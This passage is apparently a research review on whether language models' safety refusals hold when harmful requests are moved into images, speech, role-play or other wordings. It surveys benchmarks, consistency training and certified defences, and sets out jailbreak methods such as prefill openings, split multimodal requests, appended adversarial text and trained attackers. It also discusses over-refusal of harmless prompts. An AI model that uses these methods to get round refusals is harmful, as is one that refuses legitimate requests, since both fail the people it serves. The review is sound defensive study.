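Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, made the broadest comparison. They turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, using text, images, video, speech and combinations of these, and tested 11 models. They first asked each model to describe the input, and counted only the inputs it had understood. For each form, *A* is the share of those inputs that got a harmful answer, and *F* is the share that got a refusal. The safety score is

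s = (1 − A)(1 + 0.5F) / 1.5,

and the consistency score is

e^(−5σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores. A consistency score of 1 means that all the forms are equally safe.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.82 for consistency, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.04 in its safety scores. VITA-1.5, an open model, scored 0.42, a spread of about 0.17. Unified-IO2 had the highest consistency score, 0.83, but gave harmful answers to around 60% of requests in every group of forms, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of safety. The consistency score also uses averages for each form, so a model could score 1 while failing on different requests in every form. The safety score is also biased, since a model that never refused and never gave a harmful answer would get only 0.67.

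Most models did worst on requests that combined sound, pictures and text. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8% of requests in a single medium, 19.8% in two and 27.5% in all three. The rate for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 7.3% to 11.3%, so a newer model isn't always more consistent.

Results for MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model, suggest that splitting a request between media weakens refusal more than moving the whole request out of text. The model gave harmful answers to 15.6% of typed requests and to 17.6% on average across the four single-medium forms, which implies an average of about 18% for requests given wholly as an image, a video or speech. The rate was 62.3% when a typed instruction accompanied a picture of the harmful words, and 49.8% when it accompanied speech instead. Gong and colleagues' small test had much the same pattern. Refusal may depend on the instruction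 and the harmful subject appearing in the same medium, although the mixed forms also change the wording.

The MLCommons benchmark can't measure the gap between text and images because its text and image tracks used different prompts, models and attacks, with only two attacks in the image track. Goel and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with prompts altered by known attacks. The share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% across 39 models with text, and from 83.3% to 58.0% across five models with text and images. The judge also made more errors on text, wrongly flagging 29.7% of safe answers in a calibration set, compared with 9.0% for image prompts.

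Developers' own figures for images have the same limitation. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a second-hand listing of results, gives scores of about 97% to 100% for GPT-5 and 95% to 99.5% for GPT-4o in six categories of harm. Good scores on image prompts are reassuring, but they don't measure invariance unless the same requests are also tested as typed text.

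### What a voice adds

Speech carries information that its transcript leaves out. An accent can suggest where a person learned to speak but doesn't show what they intend, so it should not affect the harm judgment. Background noise should not affect it either, because it adds nothing to the request. But Pan and colleagues found that, of the 24 input forms, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on noisy speech combined with typed text, giving harmful answers to 50.8% of those requests. They had kept the noise low enough for transcription software to recover every word.

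Tone of voice is different because it can be evidence of what the speaker means. If someone is sobbing when they ask how many tablets are safe to take, a good answer should offer help as well as a number. Tone can be a reason for more care, but no tone, including anger or fear, makes a plainly harmful request acceptable. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) varied the emotion and its intensity in synthetic speech while keeping the harmful words and the speaker the same. Some combinations drew more unsafe answers than others, and those failures are hard to excuse even if emotion is relevant. The paper also cites earlier work in which accent and intonation got requests past safeguards.

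Apparent age is evidence too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its model from September 2026, applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently, so it regards age as relevant. But a voice is an unreliable guide to age. If 50 of 1,000 speakers are children, and a system flags 90% of the children and 5% of the adults, it will flag 45 children and about 48 adults. A youthful voice can justify gentler handling or a question about age, but refusing every flagged speaker would affect slightly more adults than children. An adult-sounding voice shouldn't loosen any limits, since software can imitate one.

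OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports large gains on spoken requests. On recordings from real users, the score for illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 with the previous voice model to 0.97 with GPT-Live-1. On synthetic speech, it rose from 0.63 to 0.97, and the score for self-harm rose from 0.72 to 0.98. The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real recordings, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

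The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI built the tests around cases that the previous models handled badly. Almost any different model would do better on some of those. The card also has no scores for the same requests in typed form. Testers tried childlike voices and audio distortions, but the card gives no separate results for them. Over-refusal needs measuring as well, and *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests it with harmless spoken requests that sound harmful.

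### Converting the input to text first

If refusal works best on text, a system can convert other inputs to text before judging them. The simplest way is to extract any words in an image and pass them to a text filter. Gong and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found it ineffective because a user could alter the image to get around it.

ECSO, a method from 2024, checks the model's first answer for harm. If it finds any, it replaces the image with a written description and the model answers again. Pan and colleagues tested ECSO on MiniCPM-o. The rate of harmful answers fell from 62.3% to 33.5% for text in images, from 49.8% to 35.7% for speech, and from 61.3% to 34.2% for the two together. The score on a general test of ability barely changed, from 44.8% to 44.3%.

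Harmful answers were still about twice as common as for typed requests. The check may have missed some, and conversion doesn't undo the rewording that came with the change of medium. Safety training on images and text worked better. It lowered the rate of harmful answers for text in images to 13.6%, but ability fell slightly more, to 43.7%.

ECSO reduces performance only slightly, probably because it seldom converts a harmless image into text. A system that converted every image would lose much more. For example, a model couldn't tell a patient whether a rash had spread since yesterday if both photographs were described as "a red rash on a forearm". A description can also omit the danger. If it mentions a bottle but not the bleach label, the question about drinking the contents looks harmless. For scoring, Goel and colleagues gave the judge descriptions written by people, because earlier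 tests had shown that many models didn't understand the images.

A speaker's accent shouldn't affect the model's harm judgment, but audible distress sometimes should, and transcription removes both. A voice system could use the transcript to decide what to permit, and use the sound only to add caution or support. Users then couldn't get an otherwise refused answer by sounding angry, and the model could still respond to someone who is crying.

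## Training a model to ignore the change

Converting every picture and recording to text discards details that harmless requests depend on. A developer can instead keep the original input and use consistency training, which teaches the model to respond to an altered request as it would to the plain one. Nobody has to write the correct answers, because the model's response to the plain request serves as the target. If the model refuses a plain request, training teaches it to refuse the same request when it appears inside a story.

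*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares a version of this training that targets the words of the answer with one that targets the network's internal states. The paper applies both to harmful requests in altered prompts and to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. In both cases, the model responds well to the plain prompt but badly once the prompt contains something it should ignore.

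### Training the words or the internal states

Let *x* be the plain prompt and *T(x)* the altered one. For output training, the developer first runs the untrained model on *x* and saves its answer *y*. Training then makes that same answer more likely in reply to *T(x)*, by minimising

loss = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | T(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts, and π_θ for the probability that the network assigns to the next token. The sum runs over the whole saved answer, and yₜ is its *t*-th token. For a two-token refusal, the loss is about 1.39 if the model gives each token a 50% chance and about 0.21 if it gives each a 90% chance.

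The formula doesn't define harm, so a developer that changes its refusal policy can update the model's answers to plain prompts and generate new training examples from them, without rewriting an old set of refusals.

Activation training compares the network's internal states on the two prompts:

loss = average over t and l of ‖h_θ(T(x), t, l) − h₀(x, t, l)‖².

Here *h* is the list of numbers the network computes for token *t* after layer *l*. The subscript θ marks the model in training, and 0 marks the original model, whose values of *h* stay fixed as the target. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences, so the lists (1, 2) and (1, 5) give 9.

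The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge. This shared ending includes the whole request if the alteration adds text before it, but little more than the closing format markers if the text is added afterwards. Activation training still had some effect on prompts of the second kind. A translation or a picture would also share almost nothing with the plain prompt except those markers. Output training doesn't need shared tokens, only an altered prompt and an answer to the plain one.

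Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching internal states would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions that included a user's wrong answer and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without that answer. The model then avoided the user's answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single middle layer raised the figure only to 65%, so they trained all layers.

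### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

For the tests on harmful requests, the researchers altered HarmBench requests by adding role-play, extra text or long lists of harmless questions. They kept the pairs in which a model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

Output training cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. In the table, the attack success rate is the average percentage across ClearHarm and a second set of altered harmful prompts, and the last column is the average percentage across two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

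| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Output | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both together | 6.6 | 75.7 |

Output training made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. Activation training did not significantly increase these refusals, so the untrained model probably answered about 88% of the harmless prompts, and output training lowered that share by roughly 13 points. The harmless sets together contain only 191 prompts, all chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would notice a much smaller change.

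The choice of examples probably explains much of the over-refusal. The researchers kept only examples that ended in a refusal, so a model could reduce its loss by learning to refuse anything wrapped in a story, whether or not the request inside was harmful. Training on these examples therefore taught the one-sided form of invariance. Adding harmless requests in the same wrappers, with the model's own helpful answers as targets, would teach the model to keep answering those too. Irpan and colleagues expect a mixture like this to reduce over-refusal, but they left it out to compare the methods in isolation.

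They suggest that activation training produces a cautious detector, which misses many altered harmful requests but seldom flags a harmless one. A simpler possibility is that activation training changed the model less than output training did. Some output-training runs with milder settings also gave smaller safety gains and less over-refusal, so the two methods may differ partly in how they trade safety against over-refusal.

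Using the model's own fresh answers also helped less consistently than expected. On sycophancy, output training did better than training on old answers from GPT-3.5. On harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more willing to answer one of the harmless sets after training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after training on its own, although training on borrowed answers lowered scores on a general knowledge test. The age of the borrowed answers may matter, since Gemini 2.0 Flash was only one generation behind.

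### Grading the model's own attempts

Output training teaches the model to copy finished refusals, so its examples don't show how to recover if the model starts to comply with an altered request. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead train the model on responses it writes during training, which is what "on-policy" means.

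At each step the model answers the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores that answer token by token:

δₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | T(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This time *y* is the model's own answer to *T(x)*, and π₀ gives the frozen copy's probabilities. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time after the altered prompt, while the frozen copy does so 1% of the time after the plain one. Then δ is log 80, or about 4.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the model opens with "Sorry" 10% of the time and the copy does so 90% of the time, δ is about −2.2, and training makes "Sorry" more likely. The sum of these differences, averaged over the model's answers, is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero only when the model responds to the altered prompt exactly as the copy responds to the plain one.

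Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. On a fixed set of altered prompts, output training and on-policy training both cut the attack success rate from 32–38% to at most about 4%. The methods differed more in a harder test. For each defended model, the researchers trained a separate attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that got harmful answers. Each attacker then had up to 40 tries at each of 83 new requests and needed to succeed only once per request.

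The table gives results in percent, each time for the untrained model, output training and on-policy training, in that order.

| Model | Attack success rate | Science | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 / 16.9 / 0.0 | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 / 12.0 / 1.2 | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
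| gpt-oss-20b | 94 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

The paper reports the output-training result in three incompatible ways. In the abstract, the defence success rate is 87%; in the introduction, the attacker breaks 87% of behaviours; and in the discussion of results, the average attack success rate is 5%. The detailed results give an average attack success rate of 9.6%, which means the defence succeeded about 90% of the time. The 87% in the introduction is evidently a defence rate mislabelled as an attack rate.

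Even the 90% overstates how well output training defends, because it includes gpt-oss-20b. After output training, the model scored 3.5% on a four-option science test, where guessing would get about 25%. It had mostly stopped giving usable answers to anything, so its perfect defence means little. On the two Qwen models alone, the attacker succeeded on 14.5% of requests after output training and 0.6% after on-policy training.

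On-policy training did better, but "minimal" understates the degradation. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, and all three models got worse at following instructions. The comparison also somewhat favours on-policy training. Output training used a learning rate ten times as high, which could itself have damaged the models. It also had only one saved answer per prompt, whereas on-policy training sampled three to eight new ones at every step. Han and colleagues report that output training caused more over-refusal in gpt-oss-20b, but they don't give over-refusal rates for the tests on harmful requests.

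### Which part of the network to match

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, treat all these methods as variants of one objective:

loss = average of d(f(x), f(T(x))).

The developer chooses *f*, what should match, and *d*, how to measure the mismatch. Output training matches the words, and activation training matches the state that each layer passes to the next. Gautam and colleagues added separate methods for matching attention and activity inside the *MLP*, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time.

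Attention matching reduced harmful answers to altered prompts the most on average across five open models, though its lead over activation training was within the margin of error. This is nearly the reverse of the Gemini result, where output training did best by a wide margin. Output training on altered harmful prompts barely changed Gemma 3 27B's attack success rate on ClearHarm, which was 49% before and 51% after. Irpan and colleagues had found that output training made the same model safer. The reason for the difference is unclear. Gautam and colleagues trained only small adapters added to the network. They say that full training may behave differently and that results varied between models. A developer can't assume from the Gemini figures that output training will work on another model.

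How well each method works also depends on the type of alteration. In a *prefill* attack, someone with control over the software writes the first words of the assistant's answer, such as an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. The prompt is the same with or without this opening, so methods that match internal states over the prompt have almost nothing to correct. Output training removed the effect of these openings entirely. It also worked best when users repeatedly rejected a model's answers until its replies resembled distress. All three internal methods made those replies worse.

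Both papers examined how training changes the network internally, using questions that included a user's wrong answer. As output training made Gemma 3 4B's answers more consistent, its internal states on the plain and altered prompts moved further apart. Gautam and colleagues found that the three internal methods shifted the network in similar directions, while output training shifted it in a different one. If the same holds for harmful requests, output training could make refusals consistent without making the harm judgment consistent, and little else would stop the model from complying with an altered request that got past the trained refusal.

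### Does the training carry over?

Nobody can list every change in advance, so consistency training is useful mainly if it also protects against changes that weren't in the training data. The evidence that it does is good for new examples of a familiar change, but much weaker for new kinds of change.

The two Qwen models refused new requests in new wordings, even against an attacker trained to defeat them. But the fixed prompts in training and testing all used role-play or invented scenarios, and the attacker started from examples of the same style. The experiment therefore shows that on-policy training carries over to new prompts within that style, without testing translations, ciphers or pictures. Irpan and colleagues found an encouraging improvement when they tested Gemini on a mixture of seen and unseen alterations, but the averages don't show how much of it came from each kind.

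Gautam and colleagues found similar carry-over within a family of changes. Harmless biographical facts about a notorious person can lead a model to answer as that person. They trained Gemma 3 27B to ignore such facts about Hitler and tested it on 43 other figures. Output training and MLP matching stopped the model from adopting any of the identities, although MLP matching also harmed its ordinary behaviour. But every method failed when the facts came after the question instead of before it, which a person would hardly consider a new kind of change.

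They also trained Gemma 3 27B on one problem and tested it on others. In the table, sycophancy is relative to the untrained model, the distress score runs from 0 to 10, and the last column shows how much a prefilled opening raised harmful compliance. Lower is better on every measure.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Distress score | Added compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
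| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy (MLP matching) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Altered harmful requests (output) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Repeated rejection (output) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Some training did carry over to other problems. Training on altered harmful requests made the model less vulnerable to prefills and more than halved its sycophancy, although the training included no examples of sycophancy. But training on repeated rejection raised the rate of harmful answers from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is right when a user keeps rejecting a good answer but wrong when the user is asking for something dangerous. These figures all come from one model and one training method per problem, so other models or methods may show a different pattern.

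OpenAI published a more hopeful result earlier, in December 2024. Its *deliberative alignment* method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI reported that this training carried over to requests in other languages and encodings, even when the safety examples were all in plain English. This may be because the model works out what the request says in its reasoning and then applies the rules to the plain version. In later work on divided requests, more reasoning also raised GPT-oss-120b's share of safe answers. But the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused far fewer harmful pictures than the ordinary one.

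Ordinary safety training can be much narrower. In Klerings and colleagues' experiment, safety training on harmful commands left a Llama model vulnerable to conditional requests.

A stronger test would leave one class of transformations out of training at a time. For example, a developer could train on paraphrases, padding and role-play, test on translations, and then rotate the classes. If failures fell nearly as much in the omitted class as in the trained ones, the model would have learned something more general than which particular transformations to ignore.

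### When the plain answer is wrong

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat its answer to the plain input when that input is transformed, so it helps only if the original answer is right. Both Irpan et al. and Han et al. state this as a limit of their methods.

Training a model to answer a changed request as it answers the plain English one can make it less safe, because the plain English answer isn't always the safest. Grok failed nearly twice as often in English as in Bengali, so training it to answer every Bengali request as it answers the English one could nearly double its failures in Bengali. Rewording also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate of unsafe compliance, so training it to answer every reworded request as it answers the plain one would undo some correct refusals.

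Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model had refused in plain form. But the method then depends on outside judgment, because a person or another model has to decide which plain responses are right. The alternative is to choose the best response across several versions of a request and train the model to respond to the other versions in the same way. That would fix the Grok case, but if the rule always chose the refusal, one mistaken refusal of a harmless question would train the model to refuse every version of it.

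Consistent errors are also harder to find. If a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" in English but answers it in French, a paired test will catch the inconsistency. If the model is then trained to refuse both, it passes the paired test, and the error can be found only by checking its responses against a correct answer. Gautam and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can reinforce misalignment already present in a model, and they interpret their own result on repeated rejection as support for it.

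Training can also teach a model to ignore context that should change its answer, the same excessive invariance that image classifiers showed. The pairs in these experiments train the model to disregard everything outside the plain request. That is usually right when the added text is an invented film scene, but wrong when it says that the user wants to hurt somebody. A developer could add training pairs in which the context changes the correct answer, but could not then use the model's answer to the plain request as the target.

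The on-policy method can teach some of this sensitivity if the developer reverses the pair. Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers, and trained the model to respond the same way without seeing the fact. They trained on topics such as medicines and chemicals and tested on animals, children and the outdoors. The method beat ordinary training on two of three models and matched it on the third. It also made Llama 3.1-8B give more one-sentence refusals to harmless questions, and the model's score for avoiding such refusals fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

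### Current models, with and without filters

Users of a commercial model see the combined effect of its training and any filters around it. Suppose a model refuses 80% of altered harmful requests and a filter blocks 90% of the rest. Users then see a 98% refusal rate, although one request in five got past the model. The distinction matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who runs one can leave out the filter.

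Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that accounts for this difference. The benchmarking firm tests proprietary models through their developers' services, and open models on local machines without safety filters, as a motivated user might encounter them. It therefore distinguishes refusals by the service from refusals by the model. A gap between a proprietary and an open model in the index may be due as much to filters as to training.

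The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether models still refuse when prompts use common techniques for getting past refusals. Its score is a weighted average of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything, although refusals count for more. Artificial Analysis limits the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. These should be the easiest cases for invariance, because no plausible context would justify an answer. Measuring invariance directly would require comparing each model's refusals of the same requests with and without these techniques, which the combined score doesn't do.

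Other current tests suggest that even these easy cases aren't solved. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The attempts used known attacks of one or several messages, and the headline figures don't separate the effects of training from those of filters.

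Developers' safeguards vary widely in strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to get past a model's safeguards reliably. In July, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300. FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard entirely from defences that other developers already use, so the weaker models' developers could adopt them without waiting for new research.

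Open models have to rely more on their training. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the evaluation company Arena tested 15 of them as agents in an isolated environment. Arena gave each model 735 harmful requests drawn from real conversations, running every request five times. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The MiniMax model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. That figure would have been about 95% if every run had carried the same independent chance of compliance, so the model must have refused some requests much more reliably than others.

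When an agent began by calling a tool, it complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it began by writing. Part of that gap is expected, since an agent about to refuse has little need for a tool. 凤凰网科技 also reports that in 29.5% of cases the agent refused only after it had already acted. A filter that checked only the final reply would count those cases as refusals.

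## Proving that a judgment will not change

Consistency training can make failures rarer, but testing the trained model can't rule out a failure on an untested wording. A certificate rules out failures on every wording it covers. Developers can get assurance about untested wordings in three ways. They can design the system to remove a change before judging the input (invariance by construction). They can prove that no edit below a certain size alters the decision (an edit certificate). Or they can test randomly chosen changes and calculate how common failures could be (a sampling bound).

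### Invariance by construction

The simplest method converts every variant of a request to one standard form and judges only that. Let *c* be the conversion rule. If c(T(x)) = c(x), then

R(c(T(x))) = R(c(x)),

because a deterministic judge gets the same input both times. A rule that puts all letters in lower case makes the judgment independent of capital letters, and a rule that decodes one known cipher makes it independent of that cipher. The proof works for any judge, even a huge network that nobody understands.

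The guarantee requires the converted texts to be identical. If a converter translates everything into English, and the translation of a French request differs by even one word from the English original, the proof no longer applies. Conversion can also remove differences that matter, as when lowercasing turns "AIDS" into "aids". To limit the loss, a filter can judge the standard form while the model answers the original.

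Independent parts of a prompt, such as separate documents, can be put into a standard form by sorting them alphabetically. A developer can also change how the network handles order. Language models pick up order from each token's position number and from the rule that a token can attend only to the tokens before it. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both for any part of the prompt that the software marks as a set. All the items in a set start from the same position number, and the tokens of one item can't attend to those of another.

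The second change, blocking attention between the items, keeps them distinct. Suppose one prompt lists "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another swaps the two adjectives. If the items only shared position numbers, both prompts would contain the same words at the same positions, and the network couldn't tell the prompts apart. Blocking attention ties "great" to the right city.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that reordering the items in their adapted models only reorders the network's internal lists of numbers, which leaves the output unchanged. Rounding can still break the guarantee, so the model has to run at higher numerical precision, which takes longer. They adapted five open models and tested them on multiple-choice questions, not refusals. The adapted models did at least as well as ordinary ones that received the options in random order. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*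 (McIlroy-Young, 2024) offers a similar guarantee for existing models without retraining. The brute-force alternative is to run the model on every order and take a vote, but seven questions have 5,040 possible orders.

Order-independence doesn't make a judgment correct. In Kim and colleagues' bundles, Llama 3.1-8B answered a harmful question far more often when the question came first than when it came last. An order-independent version would have the same attack success rate in both positions, but that rate could be the higher of the two. The other questions in the bundle could also affect the answer. Software that splits the bundle and judges each question alone removes that influence by construction, but it can't detect a harmful aim divided among the questions.

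The batch-independent arithmetic that Kadadekar tested is another example of invariance by construction. It covers only reruns of identical text at temperature 0.

### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, prove a one-sided guarantee for text added to a harmful request. Suppose someone appends a text *A* of up to *d* tokens to a request *P*. Their procedure, *erase-and-check*, runs a filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to *d*. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. One of them is exactly *P*, so

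E(P + A) ≥ F(P),

where F is 1 if the filter flags a text and E is 1 if the whole procedure does. Added text therefore can't lower the detection rate below the filter's rate on the bare requests. This holds for every *A* within the limit, so nobody has to run any attacks to find the guaranteed rate. It was 92% on 520 harmful requests when Llama 2 served as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small classifier trained for the task.

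The same argument works for text inserted elsewhere, as long as the procedure tries every deletion that could restore the original request. The table gives the number of checks for a 100-token prompt, including one check of the full prompt.

| Added text | Calculation | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 1 + 20 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1 + (100 + 99 + … + 81) | 1,811 |
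| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 | 166,751 |

Covering 20 scattered tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁰ checks. Even with prompts that averaged about 14 tokens, the small classifier needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. The sampling caught more than 90% of altered harmful prompts in their test, but it provides no guarantee.

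More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently, the procedure would flag about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks, 84% with 1,811 and practically all of them with 166,751. Real errors are not independent, because the shortened versions of a prompt resemble each other. The small classifier passed 98.3% of harmless prompts when the procedure removed blocks of up to 30 tokens, but those prompts were short and plainly harmless, such as a request to explain supply and demand.

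Erase-and-check will raise some false alarms however good its filter is. Removing the last four words of "How do I kill a person in this video game?" leaves "How do I kill a person". A filter should flag the shorter question, so erase-and-check must flag the longer one too. The guarantee depends on treating every short addition as irrelevant, but sometimes the addition makes a request harmless. Tramèr and colleagues found the same excessive invariance in image classifiers whose robustness proofs were correct.

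### Voting over altered copies

Erase-and-check covers added tokens but not replaced ones. *Randomized smoothing* can cover both. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, judges each copy and takes a vote. A small edit can affect the vote only through the copies where the random changes leave it in place.

Suppose each copy keeps a random *k* of a prompt's *n* tokens and hides the rest, and the filter flags a share *p* of the copies. Someone then replaces *r* tokens. A copy that hides all *r* of them is the same as before, and the chance of that is

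ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. At worst, all the other copies switch from harmful to harmless. The flagged share is then still at least

p − (1 − ρ),

and the majority verdict stands if this exceeds one half.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 10 of them, and the filter flags 90% of the copies. Replacing four tokens leaves at least 55% of copies flagged, but replacing five might leave only 48%. The certificate therefore covers up to four replacements, but the filter has to detect harm from a tenth of the text. If each copy keeps 70 tokens instead, a single replacement appears in 70% of the copies. Even a unanimous vote could then fall to 30%, so the certificate doesn't cover even one replacement.

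This arithmetic contradicts *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports certificates averaging more than 14 edited tokens with 70% of the text kept. The proof requires the gap between the winning and losing shares to exceed 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem as stated requires only 1 − 2ρ. Under the proof's condition, one edit would need a gap above 1.4, and no gap can exceed 1, so the reported certificates don't hold. The measured fall in attack success on Llama 3-8B, from 84.2% to 1.2% against one automated attack, doesn't depend on the theorem.

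SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes the voting idea practical for chat models by changing random characters in each copy and comparing the model's answers. Its guarantee assumes that text added to bypass a refusal stops working once at least *k* of its characters change. If the changes have an independent 80% chance of breaking the added text in each copy, they will break it in at least five of ten copies 99.4% of the time. If the chance is 30%, that falls to 15%, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting therefore helps only when the changes usually break the added text in a single copy.

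Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Attack success fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but levelled off above zero. They therefore allow attacks to succeed on a share ε of the sufficiently altered copies, and estimate ε from known attacks. The resulting number is more realistic, but the assurance is weaker because the proof now depends on a measured value, which could be different for a new attack.

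Other versions cover different edits. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens and certifies predictions against insertions, deletions and replacements together. This works because deletion can reduce two different texts to the same shorter text. The deletion rate depends on the text's length, and on four text-classification tasks the method multiplied the typical number of covered texts by up to 10³⁰. With 100 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra replacement multiplies the count by millions, so a 10³⁰-fold increase could mean only about five more edits.

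*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes copies of an input with random words replaced by synonyms, and discards copies whose meaning has drifted. To save computation, a language model first reduces the input to its most informative words, and the certificate covers changes to this shortened version. Changing one word of the original could change several of the words the model selects, so the certificate doesn't carry over directly to what the user typed.

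### Certificates for text and images together

A separate certificate for each medium isn't enough when a picture and a text are harmful only in combination. A small change to the picture and a small change to the text may each be within its own limit but together alter the verdict. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint bound by replacing random tokens, adding random noise to the image, and calculating the worst case for both changes at once.

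Delattre and colleagues tested the joint certificate on a filter for hateful memes, using pairs in which the text and the picture each looked safe alone. On the 100 pairs where at least one method gave a useful guarantee, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens, almost as many as a text-only certificate (3.26). When the edits could fall anywhere in the text, the average was 0.33 tokens, so the joint certificate covered no text edits for at least two thirds of the pairs. They note that changing one or two words often switches the filter's decision.

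Even these figures depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed filter labels a pair unsafe if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe, instead of requiring a majority. With 10,000 sampled copies, four unsafe ones are enough to show that an unedited pair exceeds the threshold. The low threshold makes harmful pairs easier to certify, but it may also cause the filter to flag many harmless pairs. The full calculation takes about 500 seconds per input on a powerful chip.

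### Bounding how often failures occur

A tester can also give up on covering every change and estimate how often changes cause failures. If *n* randomly drawn inputs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit *u* on the failure rate satisfies

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 370 trials, *u* is 0.81%. The stricter two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 0.99%. The method needs no access to the model's internals and works for any transformation a tester can sample, including translation.

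The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. A bound from machine-made paraphrases of 370 fraud requests doesn't cover role-play, requests about weapons, or a user who searches for wordings that change the judgment. If 0.8% of a million possible wordings change it, there are 8,000 such wordings, and a user who keeps trying may find one.

Testers may also want to know whether a transformation changes a model's answers at all. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample many answers to the original input and many to the changed one, then test whether the two sets differ in meaning by more than repeated answers to the same input do. A finding of no significant difference doesn't prove that the transformation has no effect, because a small sample may miss a real change.

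*Conformal* methods turn a filter's scores into a limit on false alarms. Suppose a filter scores a harmless prompt and 19 paraphrases of it. If each of the 20 texts is equally likely to get the highest score, the prompt ranks first 5% of the time. A rule that flags the prompt only when it ranks first therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however erratic the filter's scores are.

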